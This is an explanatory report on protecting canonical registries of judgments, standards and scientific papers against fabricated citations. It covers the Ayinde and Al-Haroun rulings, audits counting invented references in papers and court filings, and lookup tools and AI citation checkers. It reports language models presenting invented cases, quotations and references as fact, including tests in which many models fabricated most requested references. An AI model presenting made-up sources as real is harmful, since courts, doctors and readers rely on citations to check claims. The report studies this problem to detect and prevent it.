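# Keeping authoritative records trustworthy when plausible forgeries are cheap

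## What makes a record authoritative, and the ways it can be forged

Courts, standards bodies and scientific archives keep collections of records that other people cite as settled. Lawyers who cite judgments, engineers who cite standards and doctors who cite research papers expect that anyone who doubts them could find the record there. A *canonical registry* is the collection that a community treats as the final word on whether a record exists and what it contains. The authentic record in it is the *ground truth* against which people check copies, quotations and citations. People have forged such records for a very long time, but since about 2022 language models (programs that write text by predicting which words come next) have made convincing imitations easy to produce, and many of the people who pass them on don't know they are fake.

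### Two cases in the High Court

*Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is an English High Court ruling that covers both that lawsuit and an unrelated one, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Two judges ruled on them together on 6 June 2025 because lawyers in both had cited court decisions that do not exist.

Frederick Ayinde was challenging a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five invented cases. She gave one of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, the reference [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister denied using AI. The court concluded that either she had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used an AI tool and her denial was untrue.

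In *Al-Haroun*, the claimant, who wanted £89.4 million from two financial companies, did legal research using publicly available AI tools and other sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. A judicial assistant went through the 45 resulting citations. Eighteen of the cases do not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who received the citations. Many of the others are real but do not contain the passages quoted from them or do not support the point for which they were cited.

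An earlier judge had ordered Ayinde's barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any, partly because she was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not settle who had failed to train and supervise her. It said this leniency set no precedent. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and the solicitors in both cases to theirs. It also concluded that ample published guidance had not been enough, and cases have continued since. A barrister's running list of suspected and confirmed UK cases reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In its first case about a lawyer's use of AI, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) ordered that a foreign lawyer be struck off.

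The High Court said that lawyers who do research with AI must check the results against "authoritative sources", which it listed: the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A tax tribunal had earlier suggested some easier precautions, such as telling the AI tool not to answer when it is unsure, but the High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk.

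### Where a registry gets its authority

*The characteristics of a register* (2015), published by the UK Government Digital Service while officials were building government lists of things like companies and countries, gives a good working definition of an authoritative database. It defines a register as the only authoritative list of one type of thing. A named custodian is responsible for the list and can check new entries for fraud and error, every record has a stable and unique identifier, and outsiders can verify the history of changes. One reader rightly objected in the comments that the register of births, deaths and marriages is obviously a register even though it cannot prove its integrity digitally. The authority comes from the institution behind the list, and the technical features only make the list easier to verify.

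The institution for English judgments is the National Archives, whose free service Find Case Law opened in April 2022. It started with about 50,000 judgments, according to *Mission possible*, a scholarly article on the launch. The courts supply the judgments. Natalie Byrom of the Legal Education Foundation pointed out in the government's announcement, *Court judgments made accessible to all at The National Archives*, that legislation guarantees their preservation and the public's right to obtain them. Lawyers, judges, academics and journalists rely on the service, as do the courts. The judges in *Ayinde* handed down their judgment by releasing it to the National Archives.

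Find Case Law is the natural place to check whether a judgment exists. For its exact wording in court, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction* (2012) requires advocates to cite the version in the official Law Reports if there is one. If there is doubt, the court normally relies on the printed text.

Standards work differently, because the body that keeps the registry also writes the records. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and its authority rests on their agreement. ISO (2016) published ISO 15489-1, on the management of records, and a year later Australia adopted it as a national standard, *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (Standards Australia, 2017), with a label marking it as current. Manufacturers, regulators and people who draft contracts depend on each such number referring to exactly one text. The Government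 Digital Service told its registrars to identify countries by ISO's two-letter codes and not to keep a second list.

PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical papers, is an example from science. Publishers and federally funded researchers deposit papers there, and the library screens the journals. Doctors and researchers writing systematic reviews use the archive to confirm that a paper exists and to check what it contains, but the library does not vouch for the findings.

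Each of these registries gives each of its records a lasting label, called a *persistent identifier*. Papers usually have a DOI (digital object identifier). English judgments have a neutral citation, which courts have assigned since 2001. Inner Temple Library's *Neutral citations* explains that it refers to the judgment itself rather than any publisher's report of it. In [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), the letters stand for the High Court of England and Wales and its Administrative Court, and 2435 is the judgment's number within that year.

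### Four properties that come apart

"Trustworthy" can mean four things when applied to a record. *Authenticity* means that the record comes from the body named as its issuer. *Integrity* means that it has not changed since that body issued it. *Truth* means that its content is correct. *Completeness* applies to the registry as a whole, and means that it holds every record it should.

Archivists make slightly different distinctions. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and a later summary, Duranti (2010), divides authenticity into identity and integrity. It helps to keep authenticity and integrity separate here because one can fail without the other. A forger who invents a whole judgment attacks authenticity, while one who deletes the word "not" from a real judgment attacks integrity but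 leaves the rest of the judge's words intact.

An authentic, intact record can still be false. PubMed Central can hold a paper with fabricated data exactly as its journal published it. Duranti calls the missing quality *reliability*, meaning that a reader can treat the record as standing for the fact it describes. Reliability depends on who made the record and under what controls. Her example is an email written under no particular procedure. An electronic seal or time stamp makes it an authentic record but doesn't make it more reliable. She also discusses Roman towns, where officials transcribed private agreements into public registers. The official copy could be more reliable than the original because a public procedure had produced it.

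A citation lets a reader check a claim without trusting the person who makes it, and an invented one takes that away even if the claim is true. In *Ayinde*, the barrister argued that her legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them, so the error was like a wrong label on a tin that holds the right product. The High Court thought that this analogy "entirely misses the point". She had also misstated the law, writing that the Housing Act *requires* councils to provide accommodation during a review, when the section she cited says that they *may*. A few weeks earlier, a struck-off solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases made much the same argument to another judge, who struck out his appeal.

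How much a failed search proves depends on how complete the record is. The National Archives describes its collection as the "vast majority" of the judgments that courts have made public in digital form, mostly from the early 2000s onwards, and warns that many lower-court and some tribunal decisions exist only as spoken words. The gaps were once larger. In its first three months the service failed to publish judgments in over a quarter of cases, according to the report covered in Legal Futures' *A quarter of listed cases not published by National Archives* (2023). An empty result is therefore evidence that a case is fake, but weaker evidence than it may seem. *El Gendi* was easier to refute than most because the registry held a different judgment under its neutral citation, and each neutral citation identifies only one judgment.

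### Five ways for a record to fail

The simplest failure is the *fabricated reference*, a citation to a case, paper or standard that does not exist. *El Gendi* is one example. In a Minnesota lawsuit about deepfakes, an expert witness on AI used a model to draft his report and cited academic articles that did not exist. A search of the registry for a fabricated reference finds nothing, or finds a different record under the cited identifier.

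An *altered or misattributed copy* is a version of a genuine record with different words or a different author. Examples include the quotations in *Al-Haroun* that do not appear in the real judgments and, more loosely, real cases that a lawyer cites for something the judge never decided. A search by name or number will confirm that the record exists, but someone has to read the original to find the problem.

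A *fabricated record admitted to the registry* is worse, because anyone who checks the registry will find the forgery listed as genuine. It might be a false judgment uploaded under a court's name, or a paper about an experiment that never took place, which a journal accepted and an index then listed. The Government Digital Service gave custodians up to a few hours to catch such entries before a change took effect.

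A *cloned registry* imitates a whole collection of records, typically as a website with the real registry's name and layout but with contents that its builder chose. Readers who carefully check every citation can still go wrong, because they are checking against the clone.

The last is the *genuine record changed after issue*. Changes are normal. Judges revise the text of a judgment after handing it down, which is why the Practice Direction tells advocates to cite the official transcript of an unreported case. A change is a problem when it leaves no visible trace. Paul Downey of the Government Digital Service, replying to a comment on the definition of a register, gave the example of someone who alters an entry for a short time, uses it, and then changes it back. If the register keeps no history, anyone who looks later will find nothing wrong.

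### Language models and the price of plausibility

None of these five failures requires AI, though language models have made them easier to produce. In 2008, for example, the English regulator disbarred a barrister who had gone to prison for deliberately causing a fake authority to be placed before a court.

A developer trains a language model on a *training corpus*, a very large body of text, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. As the High Court noted in a footnote, the model generates text by predicting what comes next from patterns in its training data, and its errors follow from that design. The model does not look anything up in the corpus when it answers. It may reproduce a famous case correctly because the corpus mentions that case thousands of times. Asked for a case on an obscure point, it can just as fluently produce text that looks like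 a real case but is false. False but plausible output that a model presents as fact is called a *hallucination*.

Legal citations are vulnerable to this kind of error because they follow a rigid pattern of year, court and number that is easy to complete. High Court numbering for 2026 had passed 2,300 by 10 September, according to listings on Find Case Law, so a guessed number will often match a real judgment about something else. The citation for *El Gendi* appeared to fit this pattern, although the court never established where it came from.

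Many AI products now use *retrieval*, which means they fetch documents when the user asks a question and answer from them as well as from their training. This helps a great deal when the documents are genuine, but the reliability of the answers then depends partly on which documents the system finds. The Ayinde barrister suggested that she might have read AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. Her solicitors searched the internet for her fake cases and found them only in the earlier judge's ruling and in news coverage of it. People and AI systems that search for those cases will now find them in a genuine judgment on an official database.

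Before plausible forgeries became easy to make, plausibility was some evidence of authenticity. Duranti observes that seals, special signs and witnesses' attestations support a presumption of authenticity "simply because of the difficulty of manipulating or forging them". Competent prose supported the same presumption, though far more weakly. To write a convincing page of a judgment, a forger had to know the law and the habits of judges, and most people with that knowledge had little reason to use it for forgery. Judges still use style as a clue. Mr Justice Kerr inferred from a fake case summary that its author was a lawyer whose first language was not English. In New York in 2023, Judge Castel called the legal analysis in one of ChatGPT's invented opinions "gibberish", and the judges in *Ayinde* noticed the American spelling of "emphasized". A better model, or a one-line instruction about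 spelling, would remove these clues.

Checking has not sped up as much as forging, and the work often falls to someone else. The council's solicitor in *Ayinde* could not find the five cases and wrote to say so on 4 February 2025. He searched again with a barrister's help, wrote again, and applied for costs in March. Two hearings before three judges followed, and the final judgment came four months after the first letter. A model could have written the offending paragraphs in seconds, though the barrister who cited the cases could have discovered the problem almost as quickly on a free website. Confirming that a case exists takes one successful search, and software can do it in bulk wherever it has access to a registry. Establishing that a case does not exist takes several failed searches and some knowledge of what the registry leaves out. Checking a quotation requires reading the judgment,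 which somebody had to do for the 27 citations in *Al-Haroun* that led to real cases.

Partial checking can be nearly useless. When a California judge questioned two citations in a brief, the lawyers removed those two and refiled it with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The New York lawyer, ordered to produce the cases that nobody could find, had asked ChatGPT for their contents and filed what it wrote.

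Judge Castel's list of the harms begins with wasted time and money and ends with the risk that a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. A similar doubt, apparently sincere, came up in an English tax tribunal. A taxpayer named Harber had relied on nine invented decisions. When the tribunal told her that it could not find them, she asked how it could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied each judgment in full, and that anyone could read the same judgments on public websites. She had not known that the websites existed.

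## How many fabricated references have entered court filings and scientific papers

Harber's nine invented decisions were found because somebody looked for them. Most fake citations are found that way, one at a time, so they are hard to count. Scientific papers are easier to audit than court filings because journals and preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) publish reference lists that software can read, and large public catalogues list most of the works that a genuine reference could point to. Researchers can therefore check millions of references. Counts of fake legal citations start instead from decisions in which a judge mentions a fake.

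### References that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

They tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. Their software took the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two catalogues of research papers. That left 4.9% of references without a match. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the remainder to 2.33%. Many of the rest had failed only because the software had misread the title, and a second search with cleaned-up titles brought the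 figure down to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match, or if several other papers cited a work with the same title. References that still had no match went into the final pool.

Many references in that pool are real. Some works appear in no major catalogue, and some references are too garbled to match. The share of unmatched references stayed roughly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the ordinary failure rate and attributed the growth since then to language models. They used a regression, but the idea is simple:

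fabricated references in a month ≈ (unmatched share that month − unmatched share before 2023) × all references that month

This gives a total without identifying any particular reference as fake. The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024.

| Archive | Papers examined | References examined | Excess unmatched share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
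| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of fabricated references, but PubMed Central contributes most of the total because it is so big. It takes in about three million references a month, judging by the figures in the table. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

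The team regards this figure as a lower bound, and it clearly is, because the test misses two kinds of fabricated reference. It accepts a real title with invented authors. It also accepts an invented title that several papers have already copied, because the title then passes the Google Scholar step. The team found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

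But the method could also overcount, because anything else that made genuine references harder to match after 2022 would look like fabrication. In PubMed Central the excess is only about one reference in 370, so even a small increase in ordinary errors would distort the estimate. The best evidence against such an increase is that the excess is larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers that show those signs. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since fast-moving fields may both use more AI and cite more new work that the catalogues have yet to list.

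The extra unmatched references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references match nothing rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 points. Most likely, authors accept a batch of suggestions from a language model, most of them real, without checking every one. Less experienced researchers do this more. The last-named authors on arXiv papers with such references had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, though in PubMed Central the gap was only 27%. When an invented reference names real scientists, they tend to be prominent, which makes the reference look more plausible.

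Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. The moderators don't audit reference lists, but they do turn away poor manuscripts. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still got past moderation, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

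Peer review did little better. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in journals, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. That figure may be a little high, because some of the unmatched references may have been real works that the catalogues lacked, which the journals had no reason to remove. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth markedly higher ones, but the journals in between showed no consistent trend.

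### Why the count in *The Lancet* is so much smaller

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

They started with the PubMed identifier, a number that the US National Library of Medicine gives to each paper in its index. Of 125.6 million references, 97.1 million carried one, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The software looked up each number and compared the title on record with the title in the reference. If the titles still differed after several filters for harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles, it searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the title turned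 up, the team recorded an ordinary error, a real paper with the wrong number. If it didn't, they classed the reference as fabricated.

In 2023 about one biomedical paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and for papers published in early 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had one or two. The worst example in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) is a 2025 surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake, each tailored to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain fabrications, which is worrying because doctors often read reviews instead of the original studies. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, according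 to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

Some fabricated references may have more to do with paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, than with careless use of AI. One pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene editing and nanovaccines, which looks like the work of a paper mill.

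The audit found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. At that rate, PubMed Central would gain roughly 340 fabricated references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for August 2025, about 24 times as many. The two teams studied much the same archive, so most of the difference must come from how they counted.

The *Lancet* team's reliance on PubMed identifiers probably explains much of the difference between the two counts. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so the team could detect a fake only if it carried another paper's number. They did not check the 28.5 million references without a number, and invented references are likely to be common among those. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they could check references that had no number.

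The two studies also use different standards of proof. Each of the 4,046 references individually failed a series of tests, and the team estimated the method's *precision*, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, at 91%. They did not estimate its *recall*, the share of all fabricated references that it flags, so the count could be nearly complete or a small fraction of the total, even among the references it covered. Zhao and colleagues count the entire rise in unmatched references, including any part not caused by fabrication. The true number for PubMed Central is probably well above the *Lancet* figure, though not necessarily as high as 8,000 a month.

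*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly a failed match can mislead. It corrects İlter's own January 2026 report that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The software had been reading PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters made good references look broken. In the new version, published in November, İlter took the bibliographies from the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. He reviewed 326 doubtful entries to find those 13. Most of the others were real papers, and many of the rest were blog posts, theses and technical reports.

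Zhao and colleagues guard against this kind of mistake by subtracting the baseline, which cancels out any constant rate of misreading. Still, İlter's rate is well below their 0.39% for arXiv, even though one would expect heavy use of AI in İlter's field. With 11 of the 13 fakes in two papers, İlter's sample of 50 is too small to show which figure is more accurate.

Nine of İlter's 13 are *chimeric references*, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of them have the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort, so anyone who looks up the number will find a real and relevant paper.

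Small hand-checked studies support the upward trend. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted a reference in computing education research as fake only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and some detail was demonstrably false. They found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers contained at least one. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked three leading conferences on language processing and found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

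### What 26 models produce when asked for a reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models directly in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, because an audit of published papers can't show which models invent references or how often. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The removed reference was fabricated in 50 passages and real in 19. The 26 models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. None could search the web.

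The team searched for every title in the same four databases as in the *Lancet* audit and sorted 24,518 responses into four kinds:

- In 55.4% the model fabricated the reference, meaning that no paper with that title turned up.
- In 30.9% the title was real and at least one identifier led to the right paper.
- In 12.0% the title was real but no identifier led to it. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.
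- In 1.7% the model declined to answer.

Even among the 30.9%, the list of authors was right in only about half, though the journal and year were nearly always right. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the co-authors. Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field.

Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest share of responses that were correct in every field, at 54.6%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5. Fabrication averaged 35.3% among the five models released in 2026.

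These rates are not the chance that a given reference in an AI-assisted paper is fake. The prompts demanded a complete reference, and most of the passages had already received a fake one, so they may be unusually hard. The test also excluded tools that search the literature, which many researchers now use as they write. Authors also discard some bad suggestions. These differences help explain how models can invent half of the references they supply in a test while well under 1% of references in most archives appear to be fake.

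The references the models fabricated were usually new, not copies of the fabricated ones in the original papers. A blacklist of known fakes would therefore catch few future ones.

### What the courts have noticed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main international count of fake citations in court, the *AI Hallucination Cases* database, which he built in 2025. He includes a decision when the court found or implied that someone relied on material a language model had made up. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough. Most entries involve invented cases, but the database also covers false quotations and real cases that a party misrepresented.

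Charlotin's database held 149 cases in early June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the quarterly count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 logged in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

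The decline is probably real, but the last figure exaggerates it because the quarter had five weeks left and decisions that surface later will be added. Better models may also be replacing invented cases with errors that are harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that other courts had since set aside.

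People without lawyers file most of the fakes. Hicks reports that over 800 of the more than 2,000 decisions in the database by mid-November involved licensed lawyers, and most of the others involved people representing themselves. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers' firms in 114 American cases to October 2025 and found that half were solo practices and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. She also points out that small and solo practices dominate the American profession, so the 90% is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. For one entry from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, Charlotin lists the judge as the person who used AI, with four fabricated cases.

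Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot find a case. He found 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that mentioned at least 211 invented cases: 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Self-represented litigants had filed the fakes in 87 of the 111. Macintosh Zheng has a commercial interest in the problem because he is developing a citation checker, but he argues persuasively that people represent themselves and use AI because they can't afford a lawyer, and that a neatly formatted list of cases gives them no sign that some might not exist.

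The barrister Matthew Lee's list of British cases had 76 entries in early September, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and 100 eight weeks later. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Of the entries, 24 come from employment tribunals and 17 from the High Court. His list is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed cases, and one judgment can produce more than one entry.

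Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, but that count includes undisclosed uses of AI that involved no fake citations. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

These counts include only the fakes that somebody caught. For a fabricated citation to be counted, an opponent or a judge must notice it, the court must mention it in a written decision, someone must publish the decision, and the compiler must find it. A fake usually goes uncounted if the lawsuit settles before a hearing or the judge ignores the citation. Nearly half of the Canadian decisions, 54 of 111, mention fictitious cases without identifying them, so even the number of fakes in known lawsuits is uncertain. The counts may also misrepresent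 who files fakes. If judges check briefs written by self-represented litigants more closely than those written by barristers, self-represented litigants will be over-represented.

Charlotin has found at least one filing with hallucinations that a court did not identify. In January 2026 a federal court in Kansas dealt with a brief by a self-represented plaintiff, Robby Mendez, without establishing whether any of it was hallucinated. Charlotin's own checking software flagged at least two hallucinations in the brief and several misrepresentations of real sources.

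## Looking a record up: identifiers, indexes and cloned registries

Looking a citation up is the easiest defence against fabricated references, and it would have caught the fabrication in *El Gendi* before it reached a judge. A thorough look-up has six steps. The checker extracts the citation, puts it into standard form, queries an index, compares the title or parties on record with those cited, opens the text, and checks any quotation. Software handles the first three steps well, and people often stop there, but the subtler errors only show up in the last three.

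### From a citation to a record

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. A program can send its look-up interface up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages, and get back a result for each case citation. The database covers 18,119,492 citations, according to Free Law Project's manual, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. It had nearly ten million when the look-up service opened, according to Lissner's *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*.

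An American case citation normally gives a volume, a *reporter* (a series of printed law reports) and a page. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, is 576 U.S. 644, or page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports. If a brief has "576 US 644", the software corrects the abbreviation before it searches. Some abbreviations are ambiguous. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, so the software tries all three. Each citation then gets one of five codes:

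- **200**: the database holds a decision with this citation.
- **300**: more than one decision matches. "1 H. 150" gets this code because two of the three series have a case on that page.
- **400**: the text looks like a citation, but the software doesn't recognise the reporter, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- **404**: the citation is well formed, but the database has nothing under it, as with "1 U.S. 200".
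- **429**: the request went over the limit of 250 citations, so the software did not look this one up.

Only status codes 400 and 404 suggest a fake citation, and neither proves one. A program that treated every code except 200 as a sign of a fake would reject every citation after the 250th in a long brief. The interface also skips statutes and law journals, so an invented statute gets no code.

Scientific papers are usually looked up by DOI. A DOI starts with 10, followed by a number for the registrant, a slash and a suffix that the publisher chooses. The DOI of the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references is 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3. Most journal publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, a nonprofit agency, and anyone can send Crossref a DOI and get back the title, authors, journal and date that the publisher deposited. The checker compares these with the reference and then follows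 the DOI to the article. Orduña-Malea (2025), in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, recommends both checks, and also checking the browser's address bar to see where the link led.

A Crossref lookup can also find no record for a genuine DOI, because other agencies register DOIs too. DataCite, for instance, registers DOIs for arXiv's preprints and many datasets. If a reference has no DOI, the checker has to search by title. A title search returns the nearest matches, so it nearly always returns something, and a hurried reader may mistake a similar title for the right one.

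### Real numbers on the wrong cases

CourtListener has no code for a wrong case name. Code 200 means that some decision has that number, so the user must compare the name on the returned record with the name in the brief.

An English county court case from April 2026 shows what can happen when nobody looks up a citation. In *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Judge Grimshaw (2026) considered documents that a solicitor had filed for an appeal in a small claim about the return of goods. One cited *C v C* [2021] EWCA Civ 162 as a case about court orders that label a claim totally without merit. The number is real, but it belongs to a decision about disclosing documents in family proceedings. A second document cited the same case and number for an unrelated point about amending a defective claim. Searching by name would not have helped much, since courts give many anonymised family cases the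 title *C v C*.

The appeal documents also gave *Grace v Black Horse Limited* a number that belongs to a different Grace's case against the Home Secretary, though another document cited the Black Horse case correctly. The solicitor accepted that two other cited cases had nothing to do with the appeal, which a checker could have found out only by reading them. He said that a paralegal had used electronic research tools and may have used AI. The judge said that "even the most simple of checks" would have exposed the problems.

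Scientific references go wrong in the same way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an early test in which ChatGPT supplied five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, and their PubMed numbers led to unrelated papers. A mismatch can also occur when the paper is real. In a 2024 study of references for medical reviews, only 16–20% of the real papers that models cited had the right DOI. When title and identifier disagree, the checker has to search for each separately.

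Software can do the comparison, but it needs a rule for how much difference to allow. CiteCheck AI, a commercial tool that uses CourtListener, requires names to be at least 80% similar. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tested it for LawNext on his own brief, which cited *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*. The tool rejected this genuine citation because CourtListener spells out "United States Department of Justice", which made the names only 71.7% similar. Ambrogi was happy to accept such false alarms. The tool had also caught the fakes he had planted and all the invented cases in the 2023 New York filing whose author had relied on ChatGPT.

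### How much an AI checker catches

Someone still has to open and read each case, and AI agents can now do some of that work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measures how well they do it, using a test of 1,300 short excerpts called LePhantomCite. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a real case decided, and the researchers checked these statements by hand on Westlaw, a subscription legal database. Of the 4,499 citations in the test, 1,107 contain an error.

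They tested five models, with and without tools. The tools let a model look up citations on CourtListener, search the web, open decisions and search inside them, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the share of each type of error caught by GPT-5, the strongest of the five, and Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model.

| Type of error | Example of the change | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
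| Non-existent case | 133 S. Ct. 1017 became 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% | 96.8% |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick* became *Boone v. Vinson*, with the same number | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Wrong page reference | Page 514 became page 511 | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within" became "resides within" | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Misstated ruling | A point about certain rules became one about any private policy | 84.0% | 49.6% |

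The smaller model did almost as well as GPT-5 on the first two types, which a database lookup can settle. It fell far behind on quotations and rulings, where the model has to read the decision. GPT-5 spent 46.6% of its steps searching inside decisions it had already opened.

The perfect score for non-existent cases slightly overstates performance. Judging by the percentages, the test contained only 31 of them, and the researchers made them by changing the volume, reporter or page to something implausible. Many invented cases, like *El Gendi*, have a number that belongs to another case, so they count as wrong case names.

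Page references failed for a different reason. American lawyers cite the exact page that supports a point, but the official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and free databases generally leave them out. GPT-5 could read the right passage without being able to tell whether it was on page 511 or 514, and a better model with the same sources would have the same problem. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would probably do better on quotations and rulings. Some of its misses came from running out of steps, which it did on 36.7% of the excerpts.

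The agent found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. In one example from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 when the correct volume is 276. But GPT-5's precision was only 47.6%, so more than half of the passages it flagged were fine. Half of the excerpts from briefs in the test contained an error, a much higher share than in most documents.

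### Why most flags are false alarms

When fabricated references are rare, even a good checker mostly flags genuine ones. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 references and 49 match nothing in its index. Removing entries that aren't academic works and correcting titles that the software misread leaves 15. If about four of the 1,000 references are fabricated, and all four are among those 15, then about one in 12 of the original flags was correct, and about one in four of those left after cleaning.

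The 49 and the 15 are the unmatched shares that Zhao and colleagues found across all four of their archives, while the four comes from their estimate for arXiv alone in August 2025. The example gives the right order of magnitude for arXiv, but it doesn't apply to other archives. SSRN's rate would give 19 fabricated references among the 15 flagged, which is impossible.

The general rule is:

share of flags that are right = d × b / (d × b + a × (1 − b))

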